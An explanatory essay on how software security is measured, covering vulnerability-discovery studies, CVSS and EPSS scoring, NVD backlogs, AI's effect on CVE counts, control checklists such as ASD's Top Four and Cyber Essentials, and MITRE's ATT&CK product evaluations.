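Finding and fixing a flaw reduces risk only if an attacker would otherwise have used it. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla asked whether such an attack was likely enough to justify publishing flaws. Publication also helps attackers, because many people are slow to install the fix.

Let *C*pub be the cost of the intrusions that follow publication, *C*priv the cost of earlier intrusions by attackers who found the flaw themselves, and *p* the probability that an attacker will find it if the researcher says nothing. Publishing costs *C*pub, and staying silent costs *p*(*C*priv + *C*pub) on average. Publishing is therefore better only if

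*p*(*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If *C*pub is $1 million and *C*priv is $100,000 (invented figures), *p* has to be above 91%.

The value of *p* depends on how many flaws the software has. If people find 50 flaws a year at random, the chance that they find a particular one this year is 0.5% if there are 10,000 and 50% if there are 100. When there are few flaws, though, each discovery leaves noticeably fewer to find, so the rate of discovery should fall over time. Rescorla looked for such a fall in ICAT, the predecessor of the NVD.

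Rescorla first fitted trends to the number of flaws found each quarter after release in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws) and Solaris 2.5.1 (106). None showed a significant decline. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. Pooling all 1,391 usable flaws did produce a decline, but it was biased, because software released in 2000 couldn't yet have five-year-old flaws when his data ended in 2003. Even this favorable estimate implied that finding half of the flaws would take years. Rescorla gives this half-life as 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, and his fitted exponential curve implies about 2.8.

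He concluded that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, in which case fixing flaws barely reduces the number left to find. He also argued that publishing flaws might not be worthwhile even if attackers would eventually find them all, because silence at least postpones the harm. If future costs are discounted by 3% a year, the expected cost of waiting falls to 89% of its full value on his curve. Private exploitation would then have to add about 12% to the total cost to make publication worthwhile, which he thought unlikely.

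In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data. They followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers were known for prioritizing security, from May 1998 to November 2005. ICAT often listed only recent versions as affected, which made old flaws look new. Ozment and Schechter instead went through the source code by hand to find when each flaw had entered it.

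The study counted 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of them already in the version it started with. People reported 58 of these 87 in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, which leaves one unaccounted for. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. A statistical model put the expected rate at 0.051 reports a day at the start and 0.024 at the end, and estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42. The decline was slow, however, and finding half of the original flaws took at least 2.6 years.

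The two results are compatible, because depletion in OpenBSD doesn't show that flaws run out in Windows. Ozment and Schechter picked OpenBSD because, if even its flaws didn't run out, other systems' flaws presumably wouldn't either. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, added nine years of data on Mozilla's Firefox browser, and concluded that both became less vulnerable. But XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no consistent rise or fall across a larger set of projects, although some projects had strong upward trends and others had strong downward ones.

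None of this shows how many flaws are left, because the two original studies did not measure search effort. Vulnerability reports don't record how many people looked, for how long or how skillfully. If half of the people searching OpenBSD had lost interest midway through the study period, reports could have fallen from 58 to about 29 even if the supply of undiscovered flaws had not shrunk.

Rescorla also assumes that researchers and attackers find flaws in random order. When a critic objected on a mailing list that different people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla (2004) agreed that the question needed more study. The more researchers' and attackers' discoveries overlap, the higher *p* is for any flaw a researcher finds, and the stronger the case for fixing it.

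### How a severity score works

A trivial flaw adds as much to a vulnerability count as a disastrous one. The usual remedy is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). CVSS gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which many organizations still use, an analyst rates the flaw on eight metrics, and the system converts those ratings into numbers.

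Four of the choices describe how easy the flaw is to exploit: whether the attack works over the internet (AV), how complex it is (AC), what privileges the attacker needs (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). Three describe the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each of which counts as 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The last choice is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. If it doesn't, the formulas are

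exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The base score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

Heartbleed works over the internet (0.85), is simple to exploit (0.77), and requires neither privileges (0.85) nor help from a user (0.85), so its exploitability is 3.89. It reveals secrets (0.56) but doesn't directly change data or stop the server, so its impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. The total is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5, a "high" score. Under version 2 of the system, the same flaw scored 5.0, or "medium".

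The choices require judgment. An attacker who steals a website's secret key can impersonate the site, and an analyst who counted this as a high impact on integrity would score Heartbleed 9.1, or "critical". To test how often such differences arise, the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General had pairs of its own specialists score 69 randomly chosen flaws. The pairs made identical choices for only 8 flaws, or 12%.

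The disagreement is less serious than it sounds. If two analysts agree on each choice 77% of the time, and agreement on one choice is independent of agreement on the others, they would agree on all eight only about 12% of the time. Different choices can also lead to the same score. NIST replied that its analysts train for months and that it double-checks their scores. Still, an organization that fixes only flaws scoring above a set cutoff may be acting on one analyst's opinion.

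### Severity without probability

In 2018 Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that FIRST had never properly justified the CVSS formula. The formula assigns 0.56 to "high" impact and 0.22 to "low" impact. High impact is worse than low impact, but nothing shows that it is about two and a half times as bad. Multiplying and adding such numbers has the same weakness as multiplying the 1-to-5 ratings in a risk matrix.

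They also objected that people use the score to measure risk, although it describes only a flaw's technical severity. A flaw that scores 6 on a payroll server may be more urgent to fix than one that scores 9.8 on an isolated test machine. The base score includes neither the probability of an attack nor the loss it would cause, so nobody can calculate a risk reduction from it.

FIRST largely agrees with the second criticism. Its documentation for version 3.1 states that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and tells users to combine the base score with information about current threats and their own systems. Many users look only at the base score anyway. FIRST therefore introduced separate labels in version 4, published in November 2023. CVSS-B is a base score alone, and CVSS-BTE also accounts for the threat and the user's environment.

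Version 4 also replaced the old formula. FIRST sorted the possible combinations of choices into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and derived the scores from the resulting order. This makes it clearer where the scores come from, but they are still based on expert opinion about which groups are more severe.

### Comparing scores with real attacks

In 2014, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested whether attackers actually use the vulnerabilities with high CVSS scores. They borrowed the case-control method that medical researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer, which compared how many lung cancer patients smoked with how many similar patients without the disease did. Allodi and Massacci compared vulnerabilities that the security company Symantec had seen exploited in real attacks with similar ones it had not. A high CVSS score was one of the factors they tested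 for a link to exploitation.

"Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies" (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high severity score was about as good as picking flaws at random. Published demonstration code was a significantly better guide, and the sale of an attack tool on criminal markets was the best. The paper measured risk reduction as the difference in the share of flaws exploited, which isn't the same as a reduction in losses. Its attack data came from Symantec, which could see only attacks that its products detected, so the result may not apply to targeted attacks with unusual methods.

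FIRST now publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that someone will try to exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. Because each estimate covers a fixed period, FIRST can check it against what happened, which it can't do with a severity score. For a rule that selects which flaws to fix, coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects, and precision, which FIRST calls efficiency, is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

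FIRST compared two rules in October 2023, using about 139,000 flaws, of which attackers tried to exploit roughly 3,900 over the following month:

| Rule | Share of flaws selected | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix if CVSS is 7 or higher | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| Fix if EPSS is 10% or higher | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

The EPSS rule requires about one-twentieth of the work but misses more than a third of the exploited flaws. These figures are for the third version of the model, which FIRST replaced in March 2025, so the current version's accuracy may differ.

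The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes a simpler approach. Its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, and civilian federal agencies have to fix them, generally within two weeks. If precision means the share of listed flaws that attackers have used at some point, it should be high, because known use is a requirement for listing. Coverage is lower, since the catalog had just passed 1,000 entries in the autumn of 2023 and so could have contained at most about a quarter of the 3,900 flaws in FIRST's test.

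Neither tool measures how much risk a fix removes. EPSS estimates the chance that someone tries to exploit a flaw somewhere among the organizations whose data FIRST receives, but a company needs to know the chance of a successful attack on its own systems. Suppose a flaw has an EPSS score of 10%, but the company's chance of a break-in through it is 0.1%. If a break-in would cost $1 million, fixing the flaw reduces the company's expected loss by $1,000. Using the EPSS score as the probability would give $100,000. The KEV catalog contains no probabilities, and it lists a flaw only after someone has been attacked through it.

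Attackers can also switch to another flaw. If an intruder has five ways into a network and the company closes one, the company's risk may hardly change, even if that flaw had the highest score of the five. Attackers also exploit some flaws before a patch exists. Google counted 90 such flaws in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026), though the group warns that its data may not include every case. Finding out whether organizations that patch faster suffer fewer incidents requires data on the organizations themselves.

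### Staff shortages in the data

The NVD fell behind in February 2024, when NIST let the contract for its analysts lapse. NIST hired a new contractor in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The inspector general calculated that this required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

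NIST was late in processing even urgent entries. The inspector general examined 226 flaws that CISA had added to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog before NIST analyzed them. NIST had set no standard for how quickly to process such flaws, and the inspector general applied its own standard of one weekday. NIST took longer than that to process 34% of the 226 flaws.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyze every flaw in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and limited its analysis to those that meet its criteria for priority. It attributed the change to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). NIST also stopped assigning its own severity score to every flaw. The loss is limited because nearly 80% of the organizations that submit CVE records already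 included scores by August 2025. But a vendor that scores its own product has an interest in the result, a concern NIST raised with the inspector general without providing evidence of bias.

Anyone using the database to study trends now has to account for these changes. For example, the number of "critical" flaws with NIST scores could fall after April 2026 simply because NIST is scoring fewer of them.

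### What AI does to the counts

The number of CVE records is rising faster than before. There were 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). FIRST expects about 66,000 in 2026, 37% more. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes most of the unexpected rise to AI systems that search for flaws on their own. The rest comes partly from the growth of software and partly from organizations adding old flaws to their records.

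Firefox shows how misleading a vulnerability count can be. Mozilla's engineers used Anthropic's AI models to search the browser's code, and found and fixed 271 bugs for a single release, Firefox 150. The fixes almost certainly made Firefox safer, but someone who judged it by the count would think it had become much less secure. The 271 bugs also cast doubt on earlier evidence that Firefox was running out of flaws. Some of them may be recent, but Mozilla was looking for old ones, and people had evidently missed many.

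AI also produces records of flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE records from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented records still reached the NVD, and one received a severity score of 10. People also now use AI assistants to write small programs that they run briefly and throw away. Flaws in these programs can cause harm but will probably never get a CVE record.

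It is less clear whether the danger is growing as fast as the count. Help Net Security reports that only a small share of the new flaws need urgent action and that this share has held steady. The number of urgent flaws is therefore rising with the count, although Help Net Security concludes that the burden of patching is flat. If 2% of flaws are urgent (an invented figure), there were about 960 in 2025 and there will be about 1,320 in 2026. The burden would stay flat only if the share fell. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of both exploitation and discovery.

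In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernize the National Vulnerability Database for AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Faster processing would help defenders, but it wouldn't make the number of records a better measure of security.

Automated search might eventually make vulnerability counts more informative about security, because it makes search effort easier to measure. Ozment and Schechter couldn't know how many hours people had spent looking for flaws in OpenBSD. A developer can run the same AI model with the same computing budget on every release of a program and count the real flaws it finds. A falling count would then be much better evidence that the software was improving. But the count would include only flaws that this model can find. If the developer fixed everything the model reported, the count could reach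 zero while a stronger model or a patient attacker could still find a way in.

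## Short lists of controls said to stop most intrusions

Few organizations have the staff to assess thousands of software flaws one by one, so many follow a short list of controls instead. The publishers of these lists often cite a percentage to show how well their controls work. Australia's signals intelligence agency claimed that four controls would have dealt with at least 85% of the intrusions it handled. The UK government credits its Cyber Essentials scheme with mitigating up to 99% of vulnerabilities and with 92% fewer insurance claims. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, claims that its controls defend against 86% of attack techniques. These percentages are shares of different things, so they can't be used to decide which list is best.

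### Four controls and 85% of intrusions

Australia's Defence Signals Directorate, now the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), first published its list in February 2010. By 2014 the list ranked 35 strategies. The top four were to let only approved programs run, patch applications, patch operating systems, and give administrator privileges only to people whose jobs require them.

The Defence Signals Directorate (2012) wrote that at least 85% of the intrusions it responded to in 2011 involved unsophisticated techniques that these four controls would have mitigated. *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2014), from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), gives the same figure in the present tense and adds the condition that an organization implements the four "as a package". By then, ASD had revised its rankings based on newer intrusions. It may have recalculated the 85% and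 got the same answer, or carried over the old figure.

The denominator is the intrusions that ASD responded to, many of them on Australian government networks. It leaves out attacks that existing defenses stopped and intrusions that nobody noticed. Skilled intruders are probably better at staying unnoticed, so the four controls might have mitigated a smaller share of all intrusions. ASD judged which intrusions the controls would have mitigated. The 2014 edition doesn't include the number of intrusions or a comparison between agencies with and without the controls.

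"Mitigated" may also mean less than "prevented". ASD says restricting administrator privileges helps contain an attacker's spread through the network, but only possibly helps stop the attacker's code from running. The 85% could therefore include intrusions that the controls would have limited but not prevented.

The claim changed as people repeated it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *'Top 4' strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions*, a notice explaining why the four controls had become mandatory for government agencies, gives the 85% as a share of intrusion techniques rather than intrusions. *ASD Top 35 Mitigation Strategies*, by the security company Check Point, turned the claim into a forecast that the four controls "can decrease cyber intrusions by 84%".

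A set of controls can stop most intrusions but few techniques, or the reverse. Suppose 85 of 100 intrusions use the same email attachment trick and the other 15 each use a different technique. Controls that stop only the attachment trick stop 85% of intrusions but just one of the 16 techniques (6%), while controls that stop only the other 15 techniques stop 94% of techniques but 15% of intrusions.

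In February 2017, ASD replaced its guidance with *Strategies to Mitigate Cyber Security Incidents* and expanded the four controls into the Essential Eight. According to the iTnews article *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies*, the new list also covers attacks that aren't targeted. The additions were restrictions on Microsoft Office macros, safer settings for applications such as web browsers, MFA and daily backups. The old 85% figure doesn't cover these additions. Backups don't stop an intrusion, although they can greatly reduce the damage it does.

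### Cyber Essentials and 99% of vulnerabilities

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in June 2014. It covers firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and patching. For the basic certificate, an organization completes a self-assessment that an outside body checks. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent technical tests.

The 99% comes from *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), a government-funded study at Lancaster University. The researchers drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from the public CVE lists for 2013 and 2014, replacing any that didn't suit the analysis. They then interviewed four small firms and modelled their networks on paper. Without attacking any real network, they judged whether the five controls would mitigate each vulnerability and whether it applied to each firm.

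They judged that the controls would fully mitigate 131 of the 200 vulnerabilities, partly mitigate 61 and not mitigate eight. In nearly all of the partial cases, the firm would have to wait for the vendor to release a patch. Even if partial mitigation counts as success, the success rate is 96%. The original figure of "more than 99%" covers only vulnerabilities in products that the four firms used or probably used. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a 2019 version of the study by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, puts the number of these at 137. The controls fully mitigated 95 of them, partly mitigated 40 and missed two, which gives 98.5% if partial mitigation is included. The original figure may count a vulnerability once for each firm it affected, which gives 417 cases.

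The government hired Pye Tait Consulting to write the official evaluation, and its *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) leaves out much of this. It applies the 99% to all 200 vulnerabilities and doesn't mention that about a third of the successes were partial. It also describes the 137 vulnerabilities as a result for 20 firms, but 20 firms answered a survey and the researchers assessed only four.

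Both the 99% and the study's other headline result, that no vulnerability was mitigated without the controls, depend on comparing Cyber Essentials with no protection at all. That comparison is unrealistic because three of the four firms already updated at least some of their computers automatically, and one of these also ran antivirus software. For those three, the scheme's real effect would have been smaller than the difference between 0% and 99%.

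The choice of denominator also favors patching, which helped with 87.5% of the vulnerabilities. CVE records describe known flaws, which vendors usually fix, and Such and colleagues assumed that firms would install the fixes correctly and on time. Few of these flaws would ever have led to an attack. The researchers stated that they excluded phishing and other tricks on users, dishonest insiders, and targeted attacks. The UK government is less careful on its *Cyber Essentials scheme* page, where it tells organizations that the scheme "helps protect against almost all cyber threats".

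### Ninety-two percent fewer claims

The insurance figure is different because it comes from comparing organizations that had adopted the controls with organizations that hadn't. Pye Tait quotes an early version from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, which said organizations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than those with the same policy but no certificate. The NCSC later raised this to 92%, citing the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification.

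In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said that the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security. The government used the 92% figure again in a 2025 report on its reforms, and in a 2026 press release it described the figure as the previous year's result, "proving it works". Either the result was the same in 2025, or the press release gave an older result a later date.

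A difference this large is hard to dismiss, and claims reflect losses much more directly than vulnerabilities do. But organizations that seek a certificate may have been more careful to begin with, as Pye Tait acknowledges. Certified organizations can also get the insurance at no extra cost, so they may be less likely to remember it after an incident than organizations that chose to buy a policy. The included insurance covers only £25,000, and some certified organizations told Pye Tait that they already had larger policies, which they might claim on instead.

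The government's statements give the percentage but not the number of claims behind it. If certified organizations would have made 50 claims at the other group's rate, 80% fewer means ten claims and 92% fewer means four, so the apparent improvement would rest on six claims.

The number of claims also doesn't measure how much each incident costs. According to the same 2026 press release, a significant cyber incident costs an average of £195,000, nearly eight times what the free policy covers. If claims drop by 92%, losses could therefore drop by much less, or by more.

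Pye Tait's data can't be used to check the insurance figure because it chose not to measure successful attacks, which may be rare and which organizations may not report. It surveyed 606 organizations that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that never had. Of the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organizations without certificates were about as confident in their own security, which Pye Tait attributes to overconfidence. Certified organizations also thought they would probably have used the controls anyway, rating the likelihood between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10 on average across the five areas. If they are right, certification itself changed little, even if the controls work well.

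### Techniques that a control could touch

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes 18 controls, divided into 153 specific measures called safeguards. To estimate their value, it matched them to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. CIS (2021) announced that the controls defend against about 86% of the techniques and sub-techniques in the catalogue. A basic set of safeguards, which CIS recommends to everyone, defends against 78% of the techniques used in ransomware attacks and 83% of those used in targeted intrusions.

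The security experts who help create the Center for Internet Security (CIS) controls also work with CIS to match them to the threat data, according to *CIS Community Defense Model 2.0* (2021), so the matching was not independent. CIS counts an attack technique as covered if a safeguard can mitigate or detect it, according to *CIS Community Defense Model v2.0…Coming to a Computer Near You*, but detection helps only if someone responds in time. CIS took its five main attack types from the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on real breaches, but when it announced its results, it didn't compare breaches at organizations with and without the controls.

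Even a perfectly accurate figure for the share of techniques stopped is a poor guide to the share of attacks stopped. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and the controls reliably stop 77% of the techniques available for each step. An attacker who picks techniques at random would get through all five steps only 0.06% of the time, but one who knows which techniques still work would get through every time.

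The Center for Internet Security (CIS) planned to release a third version of the model in 2026. *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), CIS's description of a June webinar, calls the model an "evidence-based answer" to whether organizations are investing in the right defenses. The evidence can expose gaps in a defense by showing which threats the controls address, but it doesn't show whether organizations that close those gaps lose less money.

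### From intrusions stopped to losses avoided

Suppose ASD's 85% figure is exactly right for an agency that suffers 100 intrusions a year. Suppose also that the 85 intrusions the four controls would stop cost $10,000 each, and that the other 15, by more skilled attackers, cost $500,000 each. These costs are invented.

| | Intrusions per year | Losses per year | Reduction in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
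| No controls | 100 | $8.35 million | – |
| Controls on every machine | 15 | $7.5 million | 10% |
| Controls on 80% of machines | 32 | $7.67 million | 8% |
| Controls on 80% of machines, and half of the attackers they stop find another way in | 66 | $8.01 million | 4% |

The controls could also cut the agency's losses by more than 85%, if the 85 intrusions they stop are the costly ones. An unsophisticated attack can be very expensive, for example if criminals use an unpatched server to encrypt a hospital's records. ASD's figure is compatible with both cases because it doesn't measure cost.

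The third row assumes that intrusions are spread evenly over the machines. Attackers who try every machine succeed more often than this implies. Suppose they email a malicious attachment to 100 employees, each of whom has a 10% chance of opening it, and the controls work on all but five computers. The chance that at least one of those five employees opens it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Protecting 95% of the computers therefore cuts the chance of a break-in by only a little more than half.

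Organizations often install only some of the controls, and certificates are a limited check on this. In the year to February 2024, 31,294 organizations held Cyber Essentials, but fewer than a third of them also passed the technical tests for Cyber Essentials Plus. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer that moved up to Plus, told Pye Tait that the assessor found things that "weren't quite right". Other standards don't guarantee the five controls either. Pye Tait surveyed 53 organizations that were certified to ISO 27001, a broader security standard, but not to Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials requirements. *Mind the security gap*, a dissertation on Cyber Essentials, notes that attackers have compromised well-known UK organizations that held a certificate at the time.

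ASD's rankings suggest that attackers change methods quickly. Between 2012 and 2014, safer application settings rose from 18th to 5th because intruders were exploiting Java and Office macros. User education fell from 20th to 28th because more intrusions used techniques that an educated user wouldn't notice. The top four controls stayed in the same order, which is some evidence that basic controls remain useful as attacks change.

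### Knowing what to do first

A small firm can't wait for a trial before protecting itself. It can hire a consultant, guess, or follow a list from people who have investigated real intrusions. Following the list is probably better than guessing, and it saves the firm from choosing among hundreds of products. Patching, at least, has independent support from the review of 18 studies of security controls.

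Lists can also make organizations look at things they have neglected, and this benefit doesn't depend on whether the true figure is 99% or 60%. One large company told Pye Tait that Cyber Essentials had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 computers at the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching.

But a list's value depends on the order of its controls, and the percentages don't establish that order. ASD's 85% is for four controls together, so an agency that can afford only two can't use it to decide which two to choose. The Lancaster study puts patching first, but a study of phishing would have been very unlikely to do so. Some recommendations also turn out to be useless or harmful. For example, ASD's 25th strategy in 2014 was to enforce complex passphrases that expire, and NIST dropped both the complexity and expiry rules in 2017.

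The lists are not all cheap to implement either. ASD rated the initial cost of two of its top four controls as high, and expected patching applications to be expensive to maintain as well. Cyber Essentials costs less, and 58% of its current and former users considered it good value in an earlier survey by Pye Tait. Even so, The Record reported that under 1% of the more than five million eligible organizations had it in early 2024. Pye Tait reports that nearly 31% of large private businesses had a certificate in 2022–23, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff, which are the least likely to have their own security experts. The number of basic certificates rose to 38,591 in the year to June 2025, which is still under 1% of the eligible total.

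Because uptake is low, the government could run a proper test by offering free certification to a randomly chosen half of a group of small firms and giving every firm in the group the same insurance. Suppose 1% of uncertified firms make a claim each year and every firm offered certification accepts it. If certification does cut claims by 92%, a trial with 5,000 firms in each half would produce about 50 claims a year from the firms without the offer and four from the firms with it.

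## Tests of security products against known attack techniques

The Center for Internet Security determined by analysis rather than experiment which attack techniques its controls should stop. Since 2018, MITRE, the US nonprofit behind the ATT&CK catalogue of techniques, has replayed known attacks against commercial security products in a laboratory and published what each product detected. Its main series tests endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on a company's computers and raises an alert when that activity looks like an attack.

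ATT&CK describes attackers' behavior at three levels. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage of an intrusion, such as getting hold of passwords. A technique is a general way to reach that goal, and a procedure is what a particular group actually did. Version 11 of the catalogue has 14 tactics and 191 techniques, according to Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*

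For each round, MITRE picks one or more real hacking groups and reproduces their typical attacks step by step on computers running the vendors' products. In the detection test, the attack runs to the end without interference. Recent rounds also include a protection test, in which the product is allowed to block the attack and MITRE records the step at which it does so.

*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains how MITRE grades each detection. "None" means the product has no record of the step. "Telemetry" means it recorded the event but didn't judge it malicious, so it raised no alarm. At the next three grades, the product raises an alarm. The alarm has no explanation at the first of these grades, identifies the attacker's goal (the tactic) at the second, and also identifies the method (the technique) at the third. MITRE also marks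 alarms that came late or only after someone changed the product's settings.

### One round, several winners

In 2020 MITRE replayed attacks by the groups Carbanak and FIN7 against products from 29 vendors. The attacks had 20 steps, which MITRE divided into 174 substeps covering 46 techniques. MITRE published the products' grades for every substep but did little to interpret them.

CrowdStrike, one of the vendors, announced that it had detected 100% of the 20 steps. Shen and colleagues checked the 174 substeps and found that CrowdStrike's product detected 152 of them (87%) and raised an alarm for 64 (37%).

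Shen and colleagues think the 100% claim contradicts the results. The claim could still be literally true if a step counts as detected when the product detects any of its substeps. The steps average about nine substeps each, so a product that detects 87% of substeps will very probably detect at least one in each of the 20 steps.

The same data can also produce several winners. Suppose three products face an attack with 100 substeps (the numbers are invented):

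| Product | Substeps recorded | Substeps that raised an alarm | Alarms that identified the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 90 | 85 | 55 |
| C | 80 | 75 | 72 |

Vendor A can advertise the best visibility, vendor B the most alarms, and vendor C the best explanations. All three claims are accurate, but a customer can't use them to work out which product would prevent the most damage.

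After the 2024 round, Palo Alto Networks claimed that its product had identified the technique every time in the last two rounds, without delays or settings changes, and called the results unprecedented. Microsoft used its ranking in the test to promote its product in December 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). MITRE doesn't rank vendors, so any ranking is someone else's interpretation of the data.

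A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek distrusts any vendor that claims 100% in a test. She thinks the vendor is probably showing only the results that suit it, using settings that would be unrealistic in a company, or treating the test as a competition instead of a chance to improve.

Comparing one year with another is equally hard. The total number of detections fell from 7,350 in 2020 to 3,098 in 2022, although there was one more participant. The 2022 attack had only 109 substeps, and MITRE had stopped counting more than one detection per substep, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the products had become worse. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that people shouldn't use the test to measure progress over time because each round is so different.

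Counting substeps also treats them as equally important. Shen and colleagues redrew the attacks as graphs that show which steps made later ones possible. In the 2022 attack, a product that missed one particular step would have had trouble connecting the attackers' preparations with everything that followed, while missing another step would not have changed the overall view of the attack. When a product acts also matters to customers. A product that blocks an attack at the first step may prevent all of the damage, yet its count would be lower than that of a product that detects 19 of 20 steps but blocks nothing until the data is gone.

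### What "coverage" of ATT&CK measures

Many companies judge security products by their coverage, the share of ATT&CK techniques they can detect. In a 2020 survey cited by Virkud and colleagues, 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to assess the products they had installed. Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising, 12 of which cited results from MITRE's evaluations.

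One study examined the detection rules of three commercial products as of October 2022 to find out whether coverage is a good measure. A rule describes suspicious activity to look for, and an analyst at the vendor labels it with one or more ATT&CK techniques.

| Product | Labeled rules | Techniques covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
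| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |

Much of this coverage came from rules that the vendors rated as low or medium risk, whose alerts busy staff are less likely to look at. Without those rules, coverage fell to 25–26%.

A technique counts as covered even if a product has only one rule for it. About 10–13% of techniques had just one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique. An attacker can usually carry out a technique in several ways, so a single rule may catch only one of them.

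No product could cover all the techniques with rules like these. The three products together had no rule for 53 of the 191 techniques. Virkud and colleagues read the descriptions of those 53 and found good reasons for leaving them out. Some techniques take place on social media or elsewhere outside the company's computers, some look so much like normal work that a rule would mostly produce false alarms, and some can be recognized only by someone who knows the company. A vendor could raise its coverage by adding rules for techniques that look like normal work, but the false alarms would leave its customers worse off.

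The labels are inconsistent too. Virkud and colleagues looked at 37 threats, such as specific malicious programs, that at least two sets of rules named. Vendors often gave rules for the same behavior different labels, all of them defensible. Suppose two products detect the same malicious program, but their vendors file it under different techniques. Each product appears to have a gap that the other fills, and a consultant might advise a company to buy both even though the second adds nothing.

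Virkud and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK is useful for explaining alerts but a poor measure of how well a product detects attacks, and one of the vendors they studied agreed. The researchers read the products' detection rules without running any attacks, so their figures don't show how many attacks the products would miss. MITRE's evaluations are better evidence of this because they test products against real activity.

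### What a replay leaves out

MITRE's test shows whether a product, with particular settings, detected particular known attack steps. A failure is probably more informative than a success, because a product that misses well-documented behavior in a laboratory, with its vendor paying close attention, will probably also miss it in an ordinary office.

One reason is that vendors can prepare for the test. On January 30, MITRE (2024) invited companies to take part in that year's round and revealed that it would cover ransomware and North Korean attacks on macOS. The results came out in December. Clancy regards preparation as a benefit because vendors improve their products before the test. He has a point, since customers get those improvements too. But the score then shows how a product performs against an attack its vendor has prepared for, and criminals don't give vendors months of notice.

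MITRE also runs the planned steps of a replay whether or not a product has detected them. This makes the comparison between products fair, but a human intruder who was blocked would probably try something else. The scenarios include no new techniques, because MITRE builds them from previously reported behavior.

Another gap in the tests concerned false alarms. A product that raised an alarm for everything would detect every attack but be useless. In a hypothetical example, a company's computers record a million events a day, ten of them malicious, and its staff can investigate 200 alerts a day. Product A flags all ten malicious events and 0.1% of the harmless ones, which makes about 1,010 alerts. If the staff pick 200 at random, they will find about two of the malicious events on average, though they would find more if A sorted its alerts well. Product B flags only nine malicious events but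 just 0.01% of the harmless ones, which makes about 109 alerts, so the staff can investigate them all and find all nine. A test that counted only detections would still rank A above B.

MITRE began recording the volume of alerts in 2024. For the 2025 round, it changed the detection test to favor accurate alerts that give security teams enough context to act. This makes the results more useful, although the right number of alerts still depends on how many people a company has available to read them.

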